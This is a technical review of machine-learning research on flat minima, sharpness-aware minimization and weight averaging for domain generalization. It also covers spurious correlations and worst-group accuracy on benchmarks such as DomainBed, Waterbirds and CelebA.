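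The larger the learning rate, the flatter a minimum must be for gradient descent to settle in it. On the curve $\tfrac12hw^2$, which has curvature $h$, a step with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies $w$ by $1-\eta h$. If $h$ is greater than $2/\eta$, each step overshoots the minimum and ends further from it than it began. Gradient descent can therefore settle in a valley with a curvature of up to 200 at a learning rate of 0.01, but only up to 20 at a rate of 0.1.

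A high learning rate during fine-tuning leads to flatter minima, but it also moves the weights further from the pretrained model. CLIP learned from much more varied data than ImageNet, and large weight changes can destroy features that would have helped under distribution shift, so the flatter models are less robust. Networks trained from random weights have no pretrained features to lose, and a high learning rate often improves their generalization. In that setting, flatness correlates with better accuracy, but the learning rate may cause both.

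The same problem affects evidence for flatness. For example, the models in Zou and colleagues' PACS results also differed in hyperparameters. The comparison between ERM and SWAD is less confounded because SWAD averages the weights of an ERM run without changing its learning rate.

Andriushchenko and colleagues also trained 200 small ResNets and 200 vision transformers on CIFAR-10, keeping only those with at most 1% training error. Among ResNets with the same augmentation and Mixup settings, flatter ones had lower test error. But across all the ResNets, $\tau$ was 0.30 with one version of the measure and −0.36 with another. The vision transformers showed no strong positive correlation, even among those with the same settings. The pattern was even less clear on corrupted images.

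They use a simple linear model to explain why no single measure works everywhere. Each coefficient $\beta_i$ is the product of two weights. With a suitable scaling, average-case adaptive sharpness equals the sum of the $|\beta_i|$, and worst-case adaptive sharpness equals the largest $|\beta_i|$. The coefficients (1, 0, 0, 0) are therefore flatter on average than (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), with a sum of 1 against 2, but sharper in the worst case, with a maximum of 1 against 0.5. Which measure is better depends on whether the true rule uses few inputs or many, and this is usually unknown for photographs.

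### Flat minima that generalize badly

*Flat Minima and Generalization* (Schliserman, Vansover-Hager and Koren, 2026) shows that even a perfectly flat minimum can generalize badly. The result is for convex losses, which have no separate valleys, and a minimum counts as flat only if the loss is exactly zero everywhere within some distance of it.

A simplified version of their construction uses a model with one weight for each of $2^n$ inputs. Each input is randomly on or off, and the correct value of every weight is zero. A wrong weight causes a loss only when its input is on. With $n$ training examples, a given input is off in all of them with probability $1/2^n$, so the chance that at least one of the $2^n$ inputs is never on during training is about 63%. The training loss doesn't depend on that input's weight, so a model that sets the weight to 1 can lie in a perfectly flat region and still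 be wrong on half of all new examples. In the full construction, a sharp minimum of the same training loss generalizes perfectly.

Sharpness-aware training can end up at such bad minima. Schliserman and colleagues first analyze a version of SAM that finds the true worst perturbation at each step. It reaches a flat minimum, but each of its $T$ steps can push the weights in a new direction that the training data leave free. If $r$ is the perturbation radius and $r_0$ the radius of the flat region, each push has length $\eta(r-r_0)$, and the loss on new data can grow in proportion to

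$$\eta^2(r-r_0)^2\,T.$$

Ordinary SAM can also generalize badly. In another example, it converges to a sharp minimum even though a flat one exists. Gradient descent with a suitable learning rate generalizes optimally in this setting.

These constructions are worst cases that need at least $2^n$ weights for $n$ training examples, or over a billion for 30 examples, and they involve no domain shift. They do show one way flatness can mislead, which is that the loss may be flat in some direction because the training data contain no evidence about that direction. In domain generalization, the loss on photographs and paintings could be flat with respect to a weight that responds only to pencil strokes, even though that weight matters for sketches. Such a weight might also take different values in different runs, and averaging would then reduce that variance.

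SAM may also help for reasons other than flatness. Wen, Li and Ma (2023), in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, found three cases among two-layer networks. In the first, flatness guarantees generalization. In the second, some of the flattest models generalize badly, and so do the models that sharpness-minimizing algorithms find. In the third, some of the flattest models generalize badly, but the algorithms still find models that generalize well, so something besides low sharpness must explain their success. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) adds that the usual account ignores the amount of training data, and suggests that flat minima may generalize badly when data are scarce.

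### Sharper models with better accuracy

Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025) argue in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* that sharpness mainly reflects the function a network has learned. In one experiment, they trained small networks to separate two rings of points and moved the rings closer together. Every network classified the test points perfectly, but the minima became sharper as the gap narrowed. When the boundary must be more precise, smaller changes to the weights can cause errors.

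They then trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10, with ten matched runs for each method. The Fisher–Rao norm in the table measures sharpness, and rescaling the layers doesn't change it. Higher values mean sharper minima.

| Training | Test accuracy (%) | Accuracy on corrupted images (%) | Fisher–Rao norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 72.0 | 58.6 | 0.03 |
| SAM | 79.4 | 66.3 | 0.11 |
| Augmentation | 88.6 | 68.8 | 3.94 |
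| Augmentation and SAM | 90.8 | 71.4 | 5.57 |

By the Fisher–Rao norm, the flattest models were the least accurate, and SAM made the minima sharper. This pattern was common, but TinyImageNet, a harder set of small photographs, was an exception. There, SAM lowered the norm from 0.48 to 0.43 and raised accuracy from 50.3% to 53.7%.

Part of the increase in sharpness may come from how closely the models fit the training set. The reported gaps between training and test accuracy imply that plain training fit nearly all the training images, while augmentation with SAM fit about 97.7%. With the usual classification loss, curvature shrinks as a network becomes more confident. For two classes, it is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the predicted probability of one class, which gives 0.09 at $p=0.9$ and 0.001 at $p=0.999$. An overconfident model can therefore look flat because its training loss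 is nearly zero. Andriushchenko and colleagues reduced this problem by dividing the class scores by their standard deviation, but sharpness still did not predict accuracy in their tests.

Mason-Williams and colleagues also cite evidence linking flatness to generalization. In one study of networks that memorize their training data before they start to generalize, preventing the minima from becoming flatter kept the networks in the memorization phase.

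### Sharpness in each domain

Song and colleagues defend flatness more specifically, arguing that SAM's poor results are evidence against flat minima of the total loss but not against minima that are flat in every domain.

Measurements on DomainNet support this. With infographics as the unseen domain, DGSAM had lower sharpness than SAM in each of the five training domains, averaging 2.98 compared with 4.79. On infographics itself, sharpness was 42.5 for DGSAM and 70.6 for SAM. DGSAM was also more accurate on DomainNet, at 45.5% compared with 44.3%.

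However, accuracy can itself affect sharpness on the unseen domain. A model that makes more confident mistakes tends to have larger gradients, so its loss rises faster when its weights move. Lower sharpness on infographics could therefore be a result of better predictions as well as a cause. The comparison also leaves out SWAD, which has the highest DomainNet accuracy of the three, at 46.5%. If sharpness in each domain explains accuracy, SWAD should usually be flatter than DGSAM by this measure.

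The results on art also weaken the defense. If SAM's minima had been flat only for the total loss, they should have been sharp on a new domain. But when Ramé and colleagues measured flatness on art, the new domain, SAM was about as flat as the SMA and less accurate. They measured flatness by the Hessian's trace, though, while Song and colleagues used the worst perturbation, so the same models could still have been sharp in a few directions.

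Cha and colleagues have another possible reply. They say their theory would still hold if another method found flat minima better than SWAD does. SAM also found less flat minima than SWAD did on PACS, so its lower accuracy there is consistent with their explanation.

### Changing flatness while holding diversity fixed

A better test would vary flatness without changing how much the averaged models differ from one another. One could train several sets of models from the same pretrained weights with SAM, using a different radius for each set but the same learning rate and data. From each set, one would choose groups of models whose predictions on the unseen domain differ by the same amount, and compare the accuracy of their weight averages. The flatness measure should be unaffected by rescaling the weights in ways that leave the model's predictions unchanged, and should be computed separately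 for each domain.

For a weight average, the earlier formula for an ensemble's squared error needs one more term:

$$\text{error of weight average}=\text{mean error of members}-\text{diversity}+\text{gap},$$

where diversity is the spread of the members' predictions around the ensemble's, and the gap is the error of the weight average minus that of the ensemble. If diversity is fixed, flatness can help only by making the individual models more accurate or by making the weight average better relative to the ensemble. The experiment should therefore not hold the members' accuracy fixed as well, because that would rule out the first possibility.

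If the flatter groups gave more accurate averages, flatness would have an effect that diversity can't explain, but if accuracy stayed the same, flatness would look like a by-product of averaging. The reverse experiment would compare groups with equally flat averages but different levels of diversity among their members. If the variance explanation is right, the more diverse groups should do better, as long as their members are equally accurate and close enough together to average.

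## Do the gains extend to spurious correlations and worst-group accuracy?

The DomainBed datasets on which averaging does well show almost no correlation shift, so testing it against misleading cues requires other data. Researchers often use Waterbirds, a dataset that places photographed birds on backgrounds from another collection. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training set, most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land, so the background predicts the label even though it has nothing to do with the kind of bird. Such a link is a spurious correlation. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on spurious correlations and not the optimizer of the same name, lists the number of training images in each group:

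| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

A classifier that used only the background would be right on 95% of these images and wrong on every bird in the two small groups. Because average accuracy doesn't reveal this failure, researchers also report worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy in any single group, which is 0% for this classifier. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) describes worst-group accuracy as a guide to performance on test data heavily skewed toward the hardest group.

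Networks trained with ERM rely too much on the background, though not exclusively. *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025) reports that ERM reaches 90.7% average accuracy on Waterbirds but only 64.9% worst-group accuracy. In a harder version, where the background matches the bird in every training image, worst-group accuracy was 46.4%, slightly below chance. The hair-color task in CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, has a similar imbalance. Only 1,387 of its 162,770 training images show blond men, so a network that labeled every man "not blond" would lose less than one percentage point of average training accuracy.

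### Averaging on Colored MNIST

If the variance explanation is right, averaging will do little to reduce such errors when every network relies on the same false cue. Ramé and colleagues tested this on Colored MNIST, which has three domains where the digit's color matches the label for 90%, 80% and 10% of images. The table shows percent accuracy on each held-out domain, with models selected on the training domains.

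| Method | 90% match | 80% match | 10% match | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 71.5 | 73.3 | 10.3 | 51.7 |
| Simple moving average | 68.9 | 71.8 | 10.0 | 50.3 |
| Prediction ensemble, 20 runs | 71.0 | 72.9 | 9.9 | 51.3 |
| DiWA, greedy | 71.3 | 72.9 | 10.0 | 51.4 |
| DiWA, all 20 runs | 69.1 | 72.6 | 10.6 | 50.8 |

The most informative test holds out the third domain. Color then matches the label for 85% of the training images, while the digit's shape can predict at most 75% of the labels because a quarter of them were flipped at random. Every network therefore learns to use color, and a classifier that used only color would score 10% on the third domain. Averaging 20 such networks gives the same result as using one.

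When either of the other domains is held out, the training data include the reversed domain. Color then matches the label for only about half the training images, so the networks learn shape and come close to the 75% ceiling. This leaves little room for improvement, and weight averaging lowers accuracy by up to 2.6 points. DomainBed trains its small MNIST network from scratch, which may make the weights harder to average. That can't explain the failure on the reversed domain, because the prediction ensemble doesn't average weights and fails there too.

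Ramé and colleagues also tested each method with model selection on the test domain. ERM then reached 21.5% on the third domain and IRM reached 58.5%, while the ensemble stayed at 9.9% and the average of all 20 runs at 10.6%. Some single checkpoints evidently relied less on color, but averaging them with the rest lost this advantage.

### How wrong models can be right together

Lin and colleagues argue that averaging can reduce the harm from spurious correlations if there are many false cues and different models use different ones. In their example of a dog with brown fur on grass, one network relied partly on the background and answered "cow", while another relied partly on the fur and answered "camel". Suppose the dog also wears a bell, which goes with goats in the training images, and a third network relies partly on that:

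| Network | Dog | Cow | Camel | Goat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses shape and background | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Uses shape and fur | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Uses shape and bell | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The average of the three networks is right even though each network is wrong, because the evidence from the shape points to the same class in every network, while the misleading evidence is spread over three classes. If two of the networks used the background and one used the fur, dog and cow would tie at 0.4. If all three used the background, the average would be as wrong as each network.

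Lin and colleagues calculate the accuracy of single networks and ensembles in a simple model with three classes. Each network learns two reliable features and three spurious ones. In the new domain, each spurious feature has a 90% chance of being replaced by one that belongs to a randomly chosen class. A single network is then 86.5% accurate. An ensemble of two networks with no features in common is 97.3% accurate, because more spurious features have to point to the same wrong class before they outweigh the reliable ones. If the networks share one reliable and one spurious feature, the ensemble is 94.6% accurate.

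They tested the idea on two ten-class versions of Colored MNIST. Each image has 32 colored patches, and in training the color of every patch perfectly predicts the label. In the first version, each patch is a separate cue and may independently take a random color at test time. In the second, all the patches have the same color, so there is only one cue. The table shows test accuracy in percent when a cue has an 80% chance of being randomized.

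| Networks in the ensemble | 32 separate cues | One cue |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.3 | 27.9 |
| 2 | 56.0 | 27.8 |
| 4 | 62.0 | 27.8 |
| 8 | 63.5 | 27.7 |
| 16 | 64.9 | 27.8 |

With 32 cues, an ensemble of sixteen networks scores more than 15 points higher than a single network. Lin and colleagues blacked out one patch at a time and found that each network relied on only some of the patches, while an ensemble used more of them. With one cue, an ensemble of sixteen scores no higher than a single network. A classifier that used only color would score 28% in this case, since the color is unchanged 20% of the time and is right by chance in a tenth of the other cases. The networks score almost exactly that, so they must all have learned to classify by color alone.

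Colored MNIST in DomainBed resembles the one-cue version, so DiWA's failure there doesn't contradict the diversification account. Even with many false cues, averaging only dilutes them. With a 90% chance of randomization, the ensemble of sixteen networks reached 34.5%, compared with 26.7% for one network.

The evidence from photographs comes from WiSE-FT, which averages a fine-tuned CLIP model with the original. On ImageNet and five shifted test sets, Lin and colleagues found many images, especially under shift, that the averaged model classified correctly although both the fine-tuned and original models got them wrong. The averaged model was wrong where both were right on only about 0.5% of each dataset. On ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A, the net gain on images where the two models were both right or both wrong exceeded the total improvement in accuracy. Heat maps of the image regions behind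 the predictions suggested that the two models used different features and that the averaged model used more of them.

That net gain was larger than the overall gain because the average sometimes did worse on images that only one model got right. Lin and colleagues blame overconfidence. On ImageNet-A, the fine-tuned model was right 37% of the time, but its average confidence was over 70%, so its wrong predictions could outweigh the original model's correct ones. They fine-tuned with Mixup and label smoothing, which both discourage extreme confidence, and then averaged as before. This raised mean accuracy on the shifted sets from 63.0% to 64.9%. Part of the gain could have come from a better fine-tuned model, but dividing the ordinary fine-tuned model's weights by a constant before averaging worked almost as well.

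These results support the claim that averaging combines different features, but they don't show that the features were spurious. ImageNet also has a thousand classes, so wrong answers can spread across many of them. The experiments with colored patches control the features, but they cover only prediction ensembles, because Lin and colleagues had no suitable pretrained network for weight averaging.

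### Ensembles and minority groups

Waterbirds and CelebA's hair-color task have only two classes, so all the misleading evidence favors the same wrong answer. If every network gives the right class a probability below 0.5, the average probability is also below 0.5 and the ensemble is wrong. An ensemble can be right even when most of its members are wrong, as long as the others are confident enough. For example, probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.3 for the right class average 0.53.

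Ko, D'souza and colleagues (2023) found in *FAIR-Ensemble* that ensembles can help a minority group more than the majority. They trained 20 ResNet-18s on CelebA's hair-color task with the same settings and without gender labels. The ensemble raised average accuracy from 92.0% to 94.0% and accuracy on blond men from 9.4% to 21.8%, though it still misclassified almost four in five blond men.

Ko and colleagues found the same pattern among the classes of CIFAR-100. An ensemble of ResNet-50s raised accuracy on the ten worst classes from 50.7% to 58.3%, and on the ten best from 92.4% to 93.5%. Average accuracy improved little after four or five networks, but accuracy on the worst classes kept rising up to 50 networks. They picked the worst classes by a single network's accuracy, so some of that gain may be regression to the mean. This objection doesn't apply to the blond men in CelebA, because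 they are a fixed group.

Their explanation is that networks disagree more on the worst classes, so averaging can help those classes more. But networks may not disagree most on the group that most needs help. *The Disparate Benefits of Deep Ensembles* (Schweighofer, Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024) studied ensembles of ten networks on 15 combinations of task and protected group in face photographs and chest X-rays. Accuracy always improved, but the group that was already better served often gained more.

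The largest effect appeared when networks predicted whether a person was young or old. The ensemble raised accuracy by 2.2 points, but the gap between men and women in the share of positive cases it identified grew by 1.7 points. On a second face dataset, not used in training, accuracy rose by 1.5 points and the gap grew by 1.5 points. The gap shrank in some other tasks. When the networks predicted gender, for example, the gap between age groups fell by 0.7 points.

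Schweighofer and colleagues then created such a gap deliberately. They trained networks to tell T-shirts from shirts, with two pictures in every input. In one group of inputs the two pictures were identical, and in the other they were different pictures of the same class, so a network could learn from either one. The networks disagreed more on the second group, and the ensemble improved accuracy there while hardly changing it on the first. In another version, the second picture was partly noise, and the difference in gain between the groups grew as they reduced the noise. This fits Lin and colleagues' results, where an ensemble also helped only if several cues were available to the networks.

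The two studies of minority groups are therefore compatible. An ensemble helps a group, large or small, when the networks classify its examples inconsistently. On Waterbirds, this would mean a gain if some networks relied less on the background than others, and almost none if they all relied on it equally. *Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* (2025) addresses a similar concern, that the members of a plain ensemble may not learn different decision boundaries, by explicitly encouraging them to differ.

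### Group labels and flatness

The most effective methods on these datasets use more information than averaging does. Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) requires a label for each training image's group, such as "waterbird on land", and minimizes the loss of the group that is currently worst:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_g\ L_g(\theta).$$

Sagawa et al. (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, found that minimizing the worst group's training loss fails by itself with large networks. Such networks fit every training example, so that loss is already close to zero and there is almost nothing left to minimize. Adding a stronger penalty on large weights, or stopping training early, raised worst-group accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points on two image tasks and one language task.

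Kim, Lim and Song (2022), in *Sufficient Invariant Learning for Distribution Shift*, add a search for flat minima. Their method, ASGDRO, minimizes

$$\max_g\ L_g(\theta+\hat\epsilon),$$

where $\hat\epsilon$ is the uphill move of adaptive SAM, a version of SAM that adjusts for the scale of the weights. They compute one move from the total loss and use it for every group, whereas DGSAM follows each domain's gradient in turn. Their reason is that measured sharpness depends on the size of the loss, which can differ greatly between groups, so separate moves could make the comparison unstable.

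With their results, we can separate the effect of group labels from that of flatness. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent. The task in CivilComments is to classify online comments as toxic or not, and the task in MultiNLI is to classify how one sentence relates to another.

| Method | Group labels in training | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
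| ERM | no | 63.7 | 47.8 | 56.0 | 67.9 |
| Adaptive SAM | no | 72.4 | 43.3 | 61.6 | 68.6 |
| Group DRO | yes | 90.6 | 87.2 | 70.0 | 77.7 |
| ASGDRO | yes | 91.0 | 90.0 | 71.4 | 79.0 |

Group DRO improves on ERM by an average of 22.5 points over the four datasets. Adaptive SAM without group labels gains 2.6 points on average but lowers the score on CelebA. Adding the search for flat minima to group DRO, which gives ASGDRO, gains 1.5 points over group DRO. That gain is uncertain because Kim and colleagues copied the ERM and group DRO scores from earlier papers. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) lists group DRO at 91.4% on Waterbirds, slightly above ASGDRO, and at 88.9% on CelebA with an error margin of 2.3 points.

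ERM's 47.8% accuracy on CelebA's worst group is also more than twice that of Ko and colleagues' ensemble on blond men. So the choice of network and training setup can affect accuracy on a minority group more than averaging 20 models does.

Group labels can help even if they play no part in training. Researchers commonly choose hyperparameters and the stopping point by worst-group accuracy on validation data, which requires group labels for that data. Just Train Twice (JTT) uses group labels only for this. It trains one network, then trains a second that gives more weight to the images the first got wrong. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* lists JTT's worst-group accuracy as 86.7% on Waterbirds and 81.1% on CelebA, most of the way from ERM to group DRO. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label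 Noise* (2026) therefore marks separately whether each method uses group labels for training or for validation. A fair test of averaging on these datasets would need the same distinction, since choosing a weight average by worst-group accuracy uses information that DomainBed doesn't allow.

Measurements of sharpness on Waterbirds weaken the case that flatness causes the gains. Kim and colleagues computed the Hessian's largest eigenvalue separately for the majority and minority groups:

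| Method | Majority groups | Minority groups | Worst-group accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 990 | 4,894 | 63.7 |
| Adaptive SAM | 972 | 5,475 | 72.4 |
| Group DRO | 131 | 447 | 90.6 |
| ASGDRO | 107 | 342 | 91.0 |

Kim and colleagues take the low values for ASGDRO as support for seeking minima that are flat in every group. But group DRO, which doesn't optimize for flatness, already lowers the minority groups' eigenvalue by a factor of eleven. A model that fits those groups well should have a flatter loss on them, so the flatness may result from the better fit. Adaptive SAM raised worst-group accuracy by 8.7 points while the minority groups' loss became sharper.

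They also propose that flatness leads a network to learn more of the reliable features. To test this, they made a two-class digit dataset in which color and shape are both reliable and the position of a white box is a false cue, then removed the color and the box at test time. With only shape available, ERM scored 57.4%, adaptive SAM 57.1%, group DRO 61.4% and ASGDRO 69.2%. Searching for flat minima helped only in combination with group labels, and ASGDRO's score varied by about six points between runs.

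Springer, Nagarajan and Raghunathan (2024), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Enhances Feature Quality via Balanced Learning*, propose a reason unrelated to flatness that SAM might improve features. With the usual loss for two classes, an image's influence on the update is $1/(1+e^m)$, where $m$ is the margin by which the network favors the right class. Once an easy feature produces large margins, most images have little influence, and the network stops learning harder features. SAM computes its update after a step that increases the loss, and this step weakens the easy feature's contribution more than the hard one's. If the step lowers an image's margin from 4 to 2, the image's influence rises from 0.02 to 0.12. The step also lowers the effective learning rate for the easy feature. In a small artificial problem, these two effects together accounted for all of SAM's benefit.

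They tested the features of ResNet-18s by training a new linear classifier on group-balanced data, where the background no longer predicts the bird. On Waterbirds, SAM lowered the error for bird type from 11.7% to 7.8% and for background from 21.8% to 19.7%. On CelebA, it lowered the error for hair color from 10.9% to 8.7% and for gender from 20.9% to 15.1%. Even with ERM, the Waterbirds features identified the bird more reliably than the background, so some of ERM's failure on the minority groups probably comes from how the final layer uses the features. Retraining that layer on balanced data requires group labels, so without them SAM's better features may not raise worst-group accuracy.

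## How much of the gain survives stronger baselines and larger pretrained models

SWAD beats the published ERM average on DomainBed by 3.6 points, but it beats Cha and colleagues' own ERM runs by only 2.7. They trained longer on DomainNet because the network did not converge in the usual 5,000 steps. Ramé and colleagues ran both ERM and the simple moving average (SMA) and found a smaller gain from SMA.

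The table shows these gains in percentage points with standard errors. The standard errors for the ERM rerun come from the results listed in *ERM++* (Teterwak, Saito and colleagues, 2023).

| Comparison | Averages (%) | PACS | VLCS | Office-Home | Terra Incognita | DomainNet | Mean gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWAD and published ERM | 66.9 − 63.3 | 2.6 ± 0.2 | 1.6 ± 0.4 | 4.1 ± 0.4 | 3.9 ± 1.8 | 5.6 ± 0.1 | 3.6 ± 0.4 |
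| SWAD and ERM rerun | 66.9 − 64.2 | 3.9 ± 0.1 | 1.8 ± 0.1 | 3.0 ± 0.3 | 2.2 ± 0.7 | 2.5 ± 0.1 | 2.7 ± 0.2 |
| SMA and ERM, random classifier start | 66.6 − 64.6 | 2.4 ± 0.3 | 0.8 ± 0.1 | 2.9 ± 0.4 | 1.6 ± 0.5 | 2.3 ± 0.1 | 2.0 ± 0.1 |
| SMA and ERM, linear-probe start | 67.1 − 65.6 | 1.9 ± 0.4 | 0.4 ± 0.4 | 2.1 ± 0.2 | 1.0 ± 1.1 | 2.3 ± 0.1 | 1.5 ± 0.2 |
| DiWA (20 runs) and ERM, linear-probe start | 67.6 − 65.6 | 2.8 ± 0.4 | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 2.7 ± 0.2 | 1.0 ± 1.1 | 3.1 ± 0.2 | 2.0 ± 0.2 |

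Each standard error combines the errors of the two scores, treated as independent. For SWAD and the ERM rerun on Terra Incognita, for example, it is $\sqrt{0.6^2+0.3^2}\approx0.7$. These standard errors are all rough because each score comes from only three runs or data splits.

SWAD's gain shrinks by 0.9 points in the fairer comparison, and longer training on DomainNet accounts for 0.6 of those points. On PACS, the correction increases the gain because the ERM rerun scored below the published figure. So averaging weights within a run gains about 1.5 to 2.7 points with a ResNet-50. The gain is positive on all five datasets, but when training starts from a linear probe, it is within the noise on VLCS and Terra Incognita.

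### What ERM gains from the same budget

A full DomainBed search trains 60 networks for each held-out domain. ERM needs this search as much as the other methods do, but keeps only one network in 20. SWAD adds only more frequent validation to each run. DiWA averages 20 or 60 of the networks, so it needs no extra training if the search used mild hyperparameters. But it takes 20 or 60 times as much training as a single network with default settings.

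More runs do little to improve ERM, because validation accuracy is a poor guide to which run will do best on a new domain. Longer runs can help more. On DomainNet, tripling the number of steps raised ERM's accuracy from 40.9% to 44.0%.

ERM++ tests how far better training can take the baseline. It keeps the ordinary loss but lowers the learning rate each time validation accuracy stops improving, and stops at the third plateau. It then retrains on all the images, including those first set aside for validation. It also starts from better ImageNet weights, trains the classifier first, lets batch normalization adapt and keeps a moving average of the weights. The full recipe scores 68.9% with a ResNet-50. Teterwak and colleagues removed one component at a time:

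| Component removed | Average (%) | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Weight averaging | 65.9 | 3.0 |
| Better ImageNet weights | 67.6 | 1.3 |
| Retraining on all images | 67.7 | 1.2 |
| Adapting batch normalization | 68.3 | 0.6 |
| Automatic training length | 68.4 | 0.5 |
| Training the classifier first | 68.7 | 0.2 |

Weight averaging matters most, adding 3.0 points, at least as much as it adds to ordinary ERM. (The row without averaging gives 72.3% for PACS, probably a misprint for 82.3%, which would fit the average.) Without averaging, even this much-improved baseline scores a point below SWAD. ERM++ also lowers its learning rate during training, so averaging has a benefit here beyond that of a decay schedule. VLCS is again the exception, with accuracy 1.8 points higher without averaging.

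Almost all of the benefit from retraining ERM++ on all images comes from DomainNet, where accuracy rose from 45.8% to 50.8%. ERM++ with SWAD reached 49.7% on DomainNet without the extra images, so having a quarter more data is probably not the main reason for the increase. Adding SWAD to ERM++ without the extra images raised average accuracy over all five datasets from 67.7% to 68.0%. Adding DiWA to the full ERM++ recipe raised its score from 68.9% to 69.3%. Both gains are small because ERM++ already averages its weights.

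Teterwak and colleagues estimate that DiWA takes 15 times as much training compute as a shorter version of ERM++, which scored 68.4% to DiWA's 68.0%. But ERM++ started from better pretrained weights than the standard ImageNet weights DiWA used. With the standard weights, ERM++ scored 67.6% in one of their experiments and 66.6% in another. Teterwak and colleagues also chose the better weights by comparing out-of-domain accuracy on DomainBed, so ERM++ used some test information.

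### Larger networks and more pretraining data

Arpit and colleagues found that averaging helped more as the pretrained network improved. They repeated their experiments with two networks pretrained on Instagram images, a ResNeXt-50 with about as many weights as the ResNet-50 (25 million) and a RegNetY-16GF with 81 million.

| Network and pretraining images | ERM (%) | SMA (%) | Ensemble of six (%) | Ensemble of six averages (%) |
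|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 64.0 | 66.5 | 66.8 | 68.0 |
| ResNeXt-50, 1 billion | 67.7 | 71.6 | 71.1 | 72.7 |
| RegNetY-16GF, 3.6 billion | 70.6 | 75.6 | 74.7 | 76.6 |

The SMA's gain over ERM rises from 2.5 points to 3.9 and then 5.0, or from 7% to 17% of ERM's errors. The ensemble of averages gains 4.0, 5.0 and 6.0 points. Arpit and colleagues also list earlier results in which SWAD improves the RegNetY's accuracy by a similar amount, from 68.0% with ERM to 73.2%. However, the two ERM baselines for this network differ by 2.6 points, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain.

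With both larger pretraining sets, averaging the weights from a single run beats an ordinary ensemble of six models. Variance reduction alone can't easily explain this, since checkpoints from one run make more similar errors than models from separate runs do. A running average that starts early also includes weights close to the pretrained ones. Teterwak and colleagues suggest that this pulls the model back toward its starting point, which should help more when the pretrained features are better.

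### CLIP and the damage from fine-tuning

The gain looks even larger with CLIP. In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a CLIP vision transformer pretrained on 400 million web images. MIRO, one of the methods they tested, adds a loss term that keeps the network's internal features close to the pretrained ones. The table gives out-of-domain accuracy in percent.

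| Method | PACS | VLCS | Office-Home | Terra Incognita | DomainNet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP without fine-tuning | 97.0 | 82.4 | 85.4 | 33.2 | 59.5 | 71.5 |
| ERM | 85.2 | 77.9 | 75.0 | 39.0 | 50.5 | 65.5 |
| SWAD | 92.4 | 80.1 | 81.8 | 49.0 | 57.9 | 72.2 |
| SMA | 94.3 | 82.3 | 82.0 | 50.7 | 58.9 | 73.6 |
| MIRO | 96.4 | 81.1 | 85.8 | 54.3 | 57.5 | 75.0 |
| MIRO with SMA | 97.2 | 82.8 | 87.9 | 58.2 | 62.4 | 77.7 |

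The SMA scores 8.1 points higher than ERM, but ERM scores six points lower than CLIP without fine-tuning. Most of the gain therefore recovers accuracy lost in fine-tuning. The SMA still scores below the original CLIP model on four of the five datasets. Its higher average comes entirely from Terra Incognita, where CLIP recognizes few of the animals before fine-tuning.

ERM may have scored poorly because it was badly tuned. *Domain Generalization via Text-Anchored Information Bottleneck* (2026) uses a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ for CLIP, a hundredth of its rate for ResNets. DomainBed's default of $5\times10^{-5}$ is 50 times that CLIP rate. Teterwak and colleagues used the settings recommended for each method, so their ERM runs may have changed the pretrained weights far too fast. Ballas and Diou list a CLIP score of 75.5% for ERM, which is ten points above Teterwak and colleagues' ERM score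 and also above their 73.6% for SMA. The setups differ, but the two ERM scores are so far apart that the 8.1-point gain is weak evidence of how much averaging itself helps.

MIRO is a better baseline because it already preserves the pretrained features. Adding the SMA to it raises accuracy by 2.7 points, about as much as averaging does with a ResNet-50, with improvements on every dataset. Adding SWAD instead raises accuracy by 2.0 points. Teterwak and colleagues attribute SWAD's lower scores to its choice of averaging window, which may overfit the training domains.

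ERM++ reaches 78.6% with DINOv2, a vision transformer pretrained on 142 million images without labels or captions. Teterwak and colleagues did not report a version without averaging, so the effect of averaging is harder to isolate for this model.

### Test domains in the pretraining data

A network that has learned from millions of drawings on the web is already familiar with sketches. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, measured how much this matters by training CLIP models from scratch. They trained one model on 57 million natural photographs and another on 57 million randomly sampled web images, which included drawings and paintings. On seven test sets of such renditions, five of them from DomainNet, the first model scored 22.0% and the second 40.7%. On natural photographs, their scores were almost the same, at 36.9% and 37.6%.

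Removing copies of the test images doesn't solve the problem. Mayilvahanan and colleagues examined an earlier training set from which researchers had removed images similar to common test sets. At least 6.4% of the remaining images were renditions. In samples of 200 images per dataset, Teterwak and colleagues also found near-exact copies in a large web collection for 9% of the PACS images, 8% for Office-Home and 7.5% for DomainNet, but none for VLCS or Terra Incognita.

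This contamination helps both ERM and averaging, since both start from the same weights, but it could still exaggerate the difference between them. If the pretrained model already performs well on the test domain, a method scores well by changing the model as little as possible, and averaging changes it less than ERM does.

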